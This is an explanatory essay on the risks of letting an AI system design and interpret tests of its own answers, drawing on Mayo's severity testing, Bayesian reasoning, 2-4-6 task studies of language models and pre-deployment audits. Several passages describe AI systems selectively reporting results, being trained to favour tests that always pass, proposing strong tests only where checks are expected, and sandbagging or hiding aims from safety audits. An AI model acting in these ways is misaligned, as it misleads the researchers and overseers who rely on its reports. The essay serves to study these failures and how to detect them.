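# Risks when an AI system designs the experiments that test its own answers

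## What it means for an AI to set its own test

Scientists test an answer by running an experiment that could show it is wrong. An AI system that produces an answer can usually propose the experiment too, and some laboratories already let it do so. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that forms hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs the experiments and interprets the results, with little human involvement.

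An AI system sets its own test when it fills two roles. The *answerer* is the AI system whose answer is under test, and the *test designer* is whoever chooses the experiment and decides how to interpret the results. When one system does both, technicians can carry out every step honestly and still learn very little, because a false answer would probably have passed the same test. A pass of that kind is an *uninformative confirmation*.

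### The enzyme example

Suppose a research group asks an AI system how a compound kills a bacterium. The system answers that the compound blocks an enzyme, E, which the bacterium needs to live. It proposes to confirm this by adding the compound to a culture and showing that the bacteria die. The group runs the experiment, sees the bacteria die, and writes that the experiment has confirmed the mechanism.

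Nobody faked the result, but the group already knew that the compound kills the bacterium, which is why it asked the question. A compound that tore holes in the cell membrane would also have left a dead culture. Most microbiologists would spot the fault in this example (the "enzyme example" from here on). A similar fault would be harder to spot in a field where nobody has yet thought of the alternative explanation.

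Cancer research has had a real case of this, with no AI involved. Many tumours make large amounts of an enzyme called MELK. Over a dozen papers reported that cancer cells depend on it, and a drug designed to block it, OTS167, went into four clinical trials. The drug did stop cancer cells from growing. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, then used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to mutate the MELK gene itself. The cells grew about as fast as before. One melanoma line doubled every 16.8 hours with the gene mutated and every 16.9 hours with it intact. In a breast cancer line, the dose of OTS167 that halved growth averaged 10 nanomolar in cells with normal MELK and 11 in cells with mutant MELK, so the drug was evidently acting on something else.

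### Four choices

A test designer chooses the experiment, the controls or comparators, the success criterion, and which results to report. In the enzyme example, each of these choices can bias the test towards the AI's answer.

The answer "it blocks E" and the rival "it tears the membrane" both predict dead bacteria, so watching bacteria die cannot show which is right. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a system that invents experiments has to start by deriving an observable difference between the competing hypotheses. Here one is easy to find by growing bacteria with an altered form of E that the compound cannot bind to. If the compound kills by blocking E, these bacteria should survive a dose that kills ordinary bacteria, but if it kills by tearing membranes, they should die as well.

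MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes a case in which people designed the tests of an AI model's answer. A laboratory at McMaster University had found a compound, enterololin, by screening molecules for their effect on bacteria. DiffDock, an AI model that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins, then predicted that enterololin binds LolCDE, a group of proteins that some bacteria need for moving fatty proteins around. Showing again that enterololin stops bacteria would not have tested this prediction, so the researchers bred resistant *E. coli*, read their DNA, and found mutations in the genes for LolCDE. They also recorded which genes the drug switched on or off, and reduced the bacteria's supply of LolCDE. All of these results supported the prediction.

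The resistance test can give very strong evidence of how a compound kills bacteria. *SMT-738*, a paper on another compound, reports DNA sequences for 13 resistant isolates from two species of bacteria. Each isolate had a single-letter change, and all 13 changes were in two of the genes for LolCDE. That pattern would be hard to explain if the compound killed by an unrelated route.

A *control* is a parallel case that shows what would have happened without the thing under test. If 90 of every 100 treated bacteria die and 4 of every 100 untreated ones do, the compound accounts for roughly 86 of the deaths. Untreated bacteria are the obvious control for the AI's experiment. They rule out rough handling and old age as causes of death, but they can't rule out that the compound is a general poison. For that, the group needs a different *comparator* (whatever the tested thing is compared with), such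 as a nearly identical compound that doesn't affect E, given at the same dose. The dose matters because a molecule that acts on one protein at a low concentration will act on many at a high one.

*Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (Sterling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 662 papers that used one or more of eight well-studied chemical probes on cells. Good practice is to stay within the recommended dose, include the probe's inactive twin where one exists, and repeat the work with a differently built molecule that hits the same target. Only 4% of the papers did all three. For one of the probes, 1 paper in 54 included the inactive twin. An AI system that learned experimental habits from this literature would have learned to leave the twin out.

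Lin and colleagues used proper controls in their work on MELK. As a negative control, they cut the DNA where damage does no harm, and as a positive control, they cut genes that cells need to copy their DNA. Over five rounds of growth in seven breast cancer lines, cells with the harmless cut typically dwindled 1.2- to 2-fold relative to their uncut neighbours, cells with an essential gene cut dwindled 5- to 100-fold, and cells with MELK cut typically dwindled less than 2-fold. Without the positive control, a sceptic could have said that the method was too weak to detect an essential gene.

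The AI also sets the *success criterion*, the rule for which results count as the answer passing. Its rule was "the bacteria die", with no dose, deadline or share of cells that must die, so a culture that loses half its cells after two days at an enormous dose passes. The rule also doesn't include any result that would count against enzyme E in particular. A stricter rule, written before the experiment starts, might require the compound to kill 99% of ordinary bacteria within a day, at a dose that most bacteria with the altered enzyme survive.

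Selective reporting can undo all of this. Suppose the group tests six strains at three doses and asks the AI to write up the eighteen results. One strain makes ten times the usual amount of E, so it should be harder to kill if the answer is right. It dies as easily as the others, which counts against the answer. The AI could present only the five strains that fit the answer and set the sixth aside as a growth anomaly, without writing a false sentence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems (which carry out a whole study, from hypothesis to written report), lists disclosure of every test attempted among the steps that current systems most often omit.

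### Putting numbers on a test

The *null hypothesis* is the possibility that an experiment is meant to rule out, usually that the treatment makes no difference. For example, a researcher might have five pairs of dishes and treat one dish in each pair with a compound. If the compound does nothing, the treated dish in any given pair has a probability of 1/2 of showing the weaker growth.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the treated dish does worse in all five pairs, the p-value is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, about 0.03. Researchers in many fields call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant.

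A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the answer is wrong. In the enzyme example, the null hypothesis is that the compound is harmless, so the p-value hardly concerns the answer at all. Testing a thousand pairs of dishes could bring the p-value close to zero without changing how plausible the rival membrane explanation is.

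Two other rates are better measures of a test's quality. Suppose somebody tries a better test than the AI's on 100 true answers and 100 false ones. It passes 80 of the true answers, so its *power* is 80%, and 10 of the false ones, so its *false positive rate* is 10%. Statistics courses usually define the false positive rate against the null hypothesis alone, but a rate used to judge an answer must also cover the other ways the answer could be false, including that the compound kills by a different route.

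Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of a pass: 80% / 10% = 8. A pass is eight times as probable if the answer is true as if it is false. *Bayes' rule* says what to do with that number:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Someone who gave the answer a 20% chance before the test held odds of 1 to 4. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the experiment looked. The killing test in the enzyme example has a ratio close to 1.

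### Why a system would propose a weak test

An AI system might propose the killing test for any of three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The test may repeat the mistake behind the answer. Suppose the system learned from papers that say the compound blocks only E. It then has no serious alternative explanation to consider, and if the papers were right, dead bacteria would be decent evidence that the compound kills by blocking E. Human researchers have made the same kind of mistake. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, examined a set of drugs whose target proteins earlier studies had called essential to cancer cells. Those studies had relied mostly on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that often silences the wrong ones too, and on small-molecule inhibitors, which also hit unintended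 targets. Using CRISPR, Lin and colleagues found that the cells did not need the proteins and that every drug in the set worked just as well without its supposed target. Asking the same system to think harder is unlikely to fix this, so the test has to come from a person, system or method that does not share the error.

Another possibility is that training has rewarded answers that look confirmed. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Suppose a system's answers are right 30% of the time and its score goes up whenever a proposed experiment comes out positive. A test that only true answers can pass would raise its score 30% of the time, while a test that every answer passes would raise it every time. Training would push the system towards the second kind of test, even if the system had no view about being believed.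 To prevent this, developers would have to reward a proposed test for its ability to fail false answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a related hazard in systems that take a published method, propose an improvement and iterate until a gain appears. The gain may come from an incidental change in the code.

Another possible cause is that the system wants its answer accepted. "Wants" need only mean that the system selects its outputs for their effect on what people believe, and would select different ones if those worked better. Such a system would deliberately propose an uninformative test as the one that could refute its answer. This is the only one of the three causes that needs intent, and it's the hardest to fix, since the system could propose excellent tests wherever it expected someone to check. Better scoring might only teach it where the checks are, so it's safer not to let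 it choose the test.

The proposal looks the same in all three cases, but mentioning the rival membrane explanation to the system and asking again may help a little in telling them apart. A system that had never considered that explanation should now propose a better experiment. If it keeps proposing the killing test, an inherited mistake becomes less likely, though that alone wouldn't distinguish bad training from intent.

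### Oracles and the appeal of experiment

The literature on *oracles*, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions, is mainly concerned with the AI's intent. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, an oracle that is able to talk its users into releasing it and motivated to do so.

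Experiment looks like a natural defence against an adversarial AI system. A clever enough system might persuade a reader of almost anything, but its arguments can't change whether a bacterium survives. The people checking can observe the result without following the system's reasoning, which may be beyond them.

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs, there is a small probability that the oracle's answer stays hidden from everyone and an automatic process scores it against the real outcome. In every other case, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anybody reads the answer. Manipulating readers therefore does not increase its reward, and its best policy is to answer accurately. The design works only if somebody has specified the check in advance. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if people actually test the treatment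 when the answer stays hidden.

Their other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. They use it to ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, a question with no obvious way to check the answer. They suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. In both designs the questioner sets the test, including what the oracle's answer is compared with.

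Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the AI a larger role in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that assigns probabilities to many theories at once. The same system generates experiments, favouring those that should most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right, and humans carry them out. The appeal is that research could speed up without anyone building an AI that acts in the world.

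In principle, this rule would reject the killing test. If the system gives real weight to both the enzyme and the membrane, and both predict dead bacteria, the experiment can't distinguish between them and scores zero on that question. But this protection depends on which theories are on the list. To train the part that estimates how informative an experiment would be, the plan is to draw theories from the system's own distribution and simulate results as if each were true. A rival to which the system gives almost no weight will almost never appear in those simulations, so an experiment that could reveal it gets little credit. Removing the system's goals, if Bengio and colleagues can do it, would address intent but would not correct the inherited mistake. They also warn that a system designing real experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and they propose to exclude such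 tampering from the experiments it can choose.

How much it matters that an AI sets its own test depends on how difficult and expensive it is to run a second one. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can verify a candidate solution easily, often as soon as it appears. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive and give only part of the answer, so researchers may run one experiment when they would have liked to run ten. In the workflow Zitnik describes, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, and the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

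## Working out what the test would show if the answer were false

A group that can run only one experiment can still ask beforehand how often a false answer would pass it. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science around that question. In his view, a hypothesis earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and gains little from merely agreeing with data. He called such attempts severe tests, but he never defined "severe" precisely and doubted that a formula could.

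Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, took up the problem in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She sets two conditions that data must meet before they count as evidence for a claim:

1. The data fit the claim.
2. The test would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

*Severity* is the degree to which a test meets the second condition. The killing test from the enzyme example meets the first condition but hardly meets the second. Mayo calls such a result "bad evidence, no test". Even a researcher or an AI system that is trying hard to find a flaw can run an experiment that could never have shown it.

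A claim can be plausible without having passed a severe test. Physicists thought the Higgs particle was probable long before they considered it well tested, which Mayo says happened around 2012.

### Two tests of the enzyme answer

Suppose the group gives the AI's answer a 30% chance of being right. The AI proposes test A, the killing test with a fresh batch of the compound. A colleague proposes test B, the comparison with bacteria whose altered E should not bind the compound. The answer passes test B if these bacteria survive a dose that kills ordinary bacteria.

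The group estimates that test A would pass with probability 0.95 if the answer is true and 0.90 if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a pass:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

For test B the estimates are 0.80 and 0.05:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.240 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87

Test A has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so a pass raises belief in the answer by only one percentage point. Test B has a ratio of 16.

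The denominators are the overall chances of a pass, 91.5% for test A and 27.5% for test B, so training that rewards passes would favour test A.

### Listing the rivals

The figures 0.90 and 0.05 are averages over the different ways the answer could be false. To get them, the group lists the rival explanations, decides how much belief each deserves, and estimates the chance of a pass under each (all the numbers here are invented):

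| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of passing A | Chance of passing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compound blocks E (the AI's answer) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| It tears the membrane | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| It blocks some other enzyme | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| An impurity in the first batch did the killing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If no rival on the list would fail a test, the group should reject the test. Test A narrowly avoids rejection because it's a reasonable check on the batch, since a fresh one would probably expose an impurity. But the two rivals that account for 93% of the doubt would pass it as easily as the AI's answer would, so it's useless for checking the mechanism.

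The table also shows why repeating test A adds almost nothing. The first pass raises belief in the answer from 0.300 to 0.311, and nearly all of that increase comes from lower belief in the impurity explanation. A second pass, with another fresh batch, raises it to 0.315. Even if repeated passes ruled out the impurity completely, belief would stop at 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.316, because the membrane and other-enzyme explanations also predict a pass every time.

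Observational studies repeatedly appeared to show that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, and many doctors thought it unethical to give women a placebo. As Mayo recounts, the women who took the hormones were healthier, better educated and less obese to begin with. Each new study of the same type had this problem, so it could show a benefit even if the hormones had none. A large randomised trial eventually found higher risks of heart disease and breast cancer in women given the hormones.

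Rough estimates are enough to reject a bad test. If false answers passed test A 85% of the time instead of 90%, a pass would still only raise belief to 0.32. The estimate for a good test needs more care. If false answers passed test B 15% of the time instead of 5%, belief after a pass would be 0.70 instead of 0.87, so most of the effort should go into estimating that small pass rate.

### Data that the answer already fits

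Any answer to the group's question had to fit the fact that the compound kills, so that fact can't also serve as the test.

Philosophers in Popper's tradition tried to turn this into a rule that data support a hypothesis only if nobody used them to construct it. Mayo thinks the rule is too broad. Someone who counts the people in a room and announces the total has used the same data to form the claim and to support it, yet the count is excellent evidence. She asks instead whether the procedure would have found a good fit even if the claim were false. Her favourite example of a procedure that would is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the clusters of holes, which would give him bull's-eyes even if he had no skill.

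The nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce found a way to check what a test would show if the answer were false. The chemist Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon were all roots of carbon's atomic weight, and he extended the pattern to other elements, adjusting the formula in half the cases. Peirce paired the specific gravities of elements with the atomic weights of different ones, so that any match had to be an accident. He found about as many matches as Playfair had. Someone could check an AI system's explanation of a dataset in the same way, by shuffling the labels, asking the system for a new explanation, and seeing whether it fits as well as the original did.

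### Failures with more than one possible cause

If test B fails because the altered bacteria die, belief in the answer falls from 0.30 to 0.08 by the group's numbers. The AI could object, perhaps correctly, that the altered enzyme still binds the compound, or that the dose was high enough to hit other targets.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis predicts a result only together with other assumptions. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. Because of this *Duhem problem*, an AI system that interprets the tests of its own answer can blame any failed prediction on another assumption.

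Mayo describes a case from Duke University, where Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins claimed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. Over 100 people signed up for clinical trials based on their model. A student warned that the developers had removed over half the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When two researchers elsewhere, Baggerly and Coombes, kept the training and test data apart, the predictions did no better than chance. Potti answered that they hadn't used his method.

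Such excuses should be tested separately. Biologists once believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid (DNA or RNA). Stanley Prusiner kept finding infectious material that seemed to be pure protein, and at first he suspected his own preparations. But ultraviolet light and boiling, which destroy viruses and bacteria, did not eliminate the agent, while substances that destroy proteins deactivated it. At least one of those treatments should have revealed any hidden nucleic acid.

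For test B, the group could measure in a test tube whether the altered enzyme binds the compound, and find the lowest dose that kills ordinary bacteria. If these checks raise the chance that a true answer passes from 0.80 to 0.95, a failure would lower the group's confidence in the answer to 0.02 instead of 0.08. The group should do the checks before test B, when nobody has a failed result to explain away.

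### Severe tests of a weaker claim

A severe test can support less than the answerer claims. In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo considers 100 readings of water temperature with an average of 152°F and a standard error (the typical chance variation in such an average) of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150, about 98% of such samples would average less than 152, so the readings are good evidence for the claim "above 150", which passes with a severity of 0.98. The claim "above 151" gets 0.84. The same readings are poor evidence for "above 153", which gets only 0.16, because water at exactly 153 would usually have produced a higher average.

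Test B could also pass because of an explanation the group did not list. The compound may be harmless until E converts it into a poison. Bacteria whose E cannot bind the compound would then survive, just as they would if the AI were right. Suppose the group moves 0.05 of its belief from the listed rivals to this explanation, and that test B would pass with probability 0.80 if the explanation were true. After a pass, the group's belief in the AI's answer would be 0.77 instead of 0.87. Its belief that the killing depends on E in some way would still be about 0.90.

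So test B is a severe test of "the killing depends on E" but a much weaker test of "the compound blocks E". In its write-up, the AI could treat strong evidence for the first claim as equally strong evidence for the second, even if every number in the paper were correct. A drug developer who then built a stronger blocker of E might find that it kills nothing.

### The Bayesian objections

The conversion story also illustrates how Mayo and her Bayesian critics disagree. A Bayesian weights each rival by its plausibility, so an unlikely rival has limited effect. Mayo's calculation uses the rival under which the claim would pass most easily, however implausible that rival is. Applied to the table, her calculation gives test A a severity of 0.05 and test B a severity of 0.92. Adding the conversion story to the list lowers test B's severity for "the compound blocks E" to 0.20.

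Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept that severity matters but think Mayo has defined it badly. One complaint is that her definition ignores context. If the water is normally at 100°F and an emergency starts at 153, an average reading of 152 plainly calls for action, yet the claim that the temperature is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Mayo replies that what a result supports is separate from what to do about it. She adds that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and that comparing 153 with an absurdly low alternative would make any exaggerated figure look well supported.

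They also argue that nobody can judge a test without naming the rival hypothesis. One white swan is decisive evidence for "90% of swans are white" if the rival is that all swans are black, but nearly worthless if the rival is that fewer than 80% are white. Mayo uses the same example against them, pointing out that a white swan gives the 90% claim an infinite likelihood ratio over "all black" but rules out no other percentage. An AI system that can choose the rival to its own answer can therefore produce a high likelihood ratio for almost any answer.

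The deepest disagreement concerns the *likelihood principle*, which holds that the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made them, not on how the researcher collected or selected them. Van Dongen and colleagues agree that the severity of a test doesn't affect a Bayesian's assessment of data already collected. They address severity when designing the test instead, by asking for specific hypotheses with contrasting predictions. Mayo objects that a researcher can search a failed drug trial for a subgroup that did well, and the likelihood ratio for that subgroup will look strong even if the drug does nothing.

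Much of this dispute goes away if people judging an AI system's test ask what they have observed. A reader who sees only the subgroup that passed has observed that *the system reported a pass*, and even a strict Bayesian has to ask how probable that report would be if the answer were false. The likelihood ratio has to cover the whole procedure, including how the subgroup was selected.

Mayo's measure also has a technical weakness. According to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, severity doesn't converge as samples grow unless the threshold for calling a test severe changes with the sample size. The table of rivals is probably more useful in practice, with Mayo's worst case as a warning about any rival the group has dismissed.

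### Evidence that a model is safe

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a *system card*, a document reporting a developer's tests of its model. Gruber (2025) quotes its main findings on deception. Anthropic found no significant signs of systematic deception, hidden goals or *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test) in the snapshots it tested, which were versions of the model saved during training.

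The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive model would have produced the same findings as those in the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic had tested many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide further training. Nostalgebraist argued that a company that keeps doing this until most of the tests pass is bound to release a model that passes them. That model might be safe, or it might have learned to behave well only in the situations tested, or it might have noticed the tests and hidden its aims. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was hiding anything, but found little in the card to justify that doubt. The writer wanted some tests kept out of training and, for each experiment, a statement of what a misaligned model would have done.

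Two people who co-wrote the assessment replied that they had never meant it as a full argument for safety. They had mostly searched for inputs that made the model misbehave, which is harder to train against than a fixed list, although one of them conceded that training until the search finds nothing leads back to the same problem. They also thought that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. That is the right sort of argument because it addresses Mayo's second condition, but they had not measured how often these tests catch a deceptive model.

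One way to measure this is to put a *planted false answer*, one known to be false, through the same procedure and see whether it passes. Here the answer is "this model is safe", so researchers train a model to be unsafe and audit it. Anthropic had tried this before the card came out. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

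Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering nostalgebraist in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, added two harmless ones, and ran a light version of the company's real audit on all five. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them, and got all five right. Flipping a coin for each model would give the same result one time in 32.

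On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its summaries and averages obscured them among thousands of others. A company that read only the agent's summary would have cleared the other two.

The audit caught all three saboteurs, but three is also a small sample. An audit that missed 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide, so the experiment tested the audit on the easy kind of saboteur and left out the kind that worried nostalgebraist most.

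*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk of the company's deployed models, including Opus 4, contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at very low but not fully negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed that the risk was low. But its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of simple misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making it obvious. The reviewers thought this unlikely because of their experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Both are reasons for a low prior that would hold even if nobody had run the audit.

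Later work suggests that a catch rate for one kind of planted flaw may not carry over to another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical judgement. Letting the auditing agent inspect or alter a model's internal activity helped it find racial bias, but one of those techniques, steering, made it worse at finding age bias. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality showed less of the bias on one internal measure. A crudely made flawed model may therefore be easier to catch than a polished one, and an audit tested only on crude ones will look more severe than it is.

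## Checking whether the AI proposes tests that could refute it

A research group with a table of rival explanations can reject a weak test by hand, but an AI system that plans hundreds of experiments would have to do this itself. Several teams have measured how often language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, propose tests that their own answers could fail. Most of these teams used a game from psychology.

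### The 2-4-6 task

The game comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers (triples) with their reasons, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, and anyone who got it wrong could carry on.

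The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "numbers increasing by two", and tried triples like 8, 10, 12. Every triple that fits this guess also fits the real rule, so Wason kept answering yes and these tests could not refute the guess. Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule.

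Wason divided the number of triples that didn't fit the student's own idea by the number that did. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. More than half the time, students who had just heard that their rule was wrong went on to try another triple that fitted the same rule.

The killing test in the enzyme example has the same structure. If the compound really tears membranes, it kills more kinds of bacteria than the AI's answer predicts, so the answer is too narrow, like "increasing by two". The answer predicts that the bacteria will die in test A and survive in test B.

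### When a test that should succeed can still refute

Psychologists called the students' habit *confirmation bias*. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the label unfair. They separated *positive tests*, which try a case that should have the property if the hypothesis is right, from *negative tests*, which try a case that should lack it. Either type can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. For the guess "increasing by two", it works like this:

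| Hidden rule | The guess is | Triple that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | too narrow | 2, 4, 7 (negative test, gets a yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 (positive test, gets a no) |
| Three even numbers | partly right | 1, 3, 5 (gets a no) or 4, 6, 2 (gets a yes) |

If the hidden rule is "consecutive even numbers" and a student's guess is too broad, the student will never find the mistake by testing only triples that break the guess, because those triples also break the rule.

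People usually don't know which row they are in, but a positive test is often more likely than a negative one to expose an error. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 will get a disease, and a hypothesis picks out 10 people as the future patients. It's right about six of them, so it has picked four healthy people and missed four sick ones. Checking someone it picked (a positive test) has a 40% chance of exposing an error. Checking someone it didn't pick (a negative test) has a chance of 4 in 990, or about 0.4%. In general, if a hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute it as a negative one, where p is the share of all cases that have the property. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute the hypothesis whenever p is below one half, which Klayman and Ha think is the usual situation outside the laboratory.

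A reviewer can ask the AI system to write down, before each test, its current answer, the result it expects, and the result each rival explanation predicts. If all the predictions are the same, the test is useless. It would be a mistake to judge the system by how many of its proposed tests it expects to fail, because a positive test can also be a good one. If the AI had answered that the compound kills every species that has enzyme E, trying another species with E would be a good positive test.

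### Language models playing the game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each model a starting triple of numbers and 45 turns to find a hidden rule. On every turn, the model stated its current guess, proposed a new triple and learned whether that triple fitted the rule. Each starting triple fitted at least four rules. For example, the numbers 79, 43 and 31 are all prime, are all positive, are in descending order, and include at least one prime.

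The paper reports results for eleven models, counting three sizes of Qwen3 twice, once with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) and once without. Each played 80 games, and success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess. The hidden rules were generally broad, which is when this habit does the most harm.

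Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on research with people. In *Think-in-Opposites*, the model picks a property of the last triple and builds a new triple with the opposite property. In *Dual-Goal*, the model looks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, which are all the triples that aren't DAX. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which this relabelling greatly improved people's success at Wason's task, even though the participants ran fewer negative tests than usual. The participants ran positive tests of both rules, and a positive test of the MED rule serves as a negative test of the DAX rule.

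The paper reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six entries with thinking on. For the five with thinking off, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

The ratio is an imperfect guide to how well a model investigates. Switching on thinking in the largest Qwen3 raised its success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, so someone choosing by the ratio alone would have picked the less successful setting.

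*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) criticises Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess related to the hidden rule. Its 100 games use categories of things instead of numbers. A model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have 20 turns to work out that the rule is "animal". The opening examples come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates, so the first guess is usually too narrow and the model needs negative tests. An AI annotator checked the guess at each turn, and for almost every model it was too narrow more than half the time.

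The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, and the worst, GPT-5-Nano, solved 12%. Positive tests made up 27% of those GPT-5.2-Chat ran, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Across all 12, models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78).

Better testing didn't solve everything. A model can run tests that could refute its guess and still have no better guess to replace it. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter.

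All these models are old by the field's standards. Jhaveri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ-32B, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the three Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. GPT-5.2-Chat is about a year old. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested GPT-5-Mini, two GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, the newest of which came out in early 2026. Current models may well score higher, since reasoning models and larger models usually did better in both studies.

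A number game is also very different from laboratory work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit. In 53% of the runs, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it. In 68%, it gathered evidence and then ignored it. It revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, so these figures are dated too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the runs, including its own.

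Changing the software around the model made little difference in these tasks, accounting for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But Ríos-García and colleagues compared two general-purpose set-ups and didn't test a prompt for seeking refutations, so the result doesn't show that such prompts fail in laboratory work.

### POPPER: a system built to run refutations

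Another approach is to build the search for refutations into the procedure. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, call their system POPPER. It takes a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (IL-2, a signalling protein of the immune system) and works in rounds:

1. A design agent proposes a narrower sub-hypothesis to test, with its own null hypothesis. It sees the names of the available datasets and their columns, but none of the data.
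2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores whether the sub-hypothesis really bears on the main one. If the score is too low, the design agent has to try again.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code to analyse the data, and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the earlier ones, and decides whether to stop.

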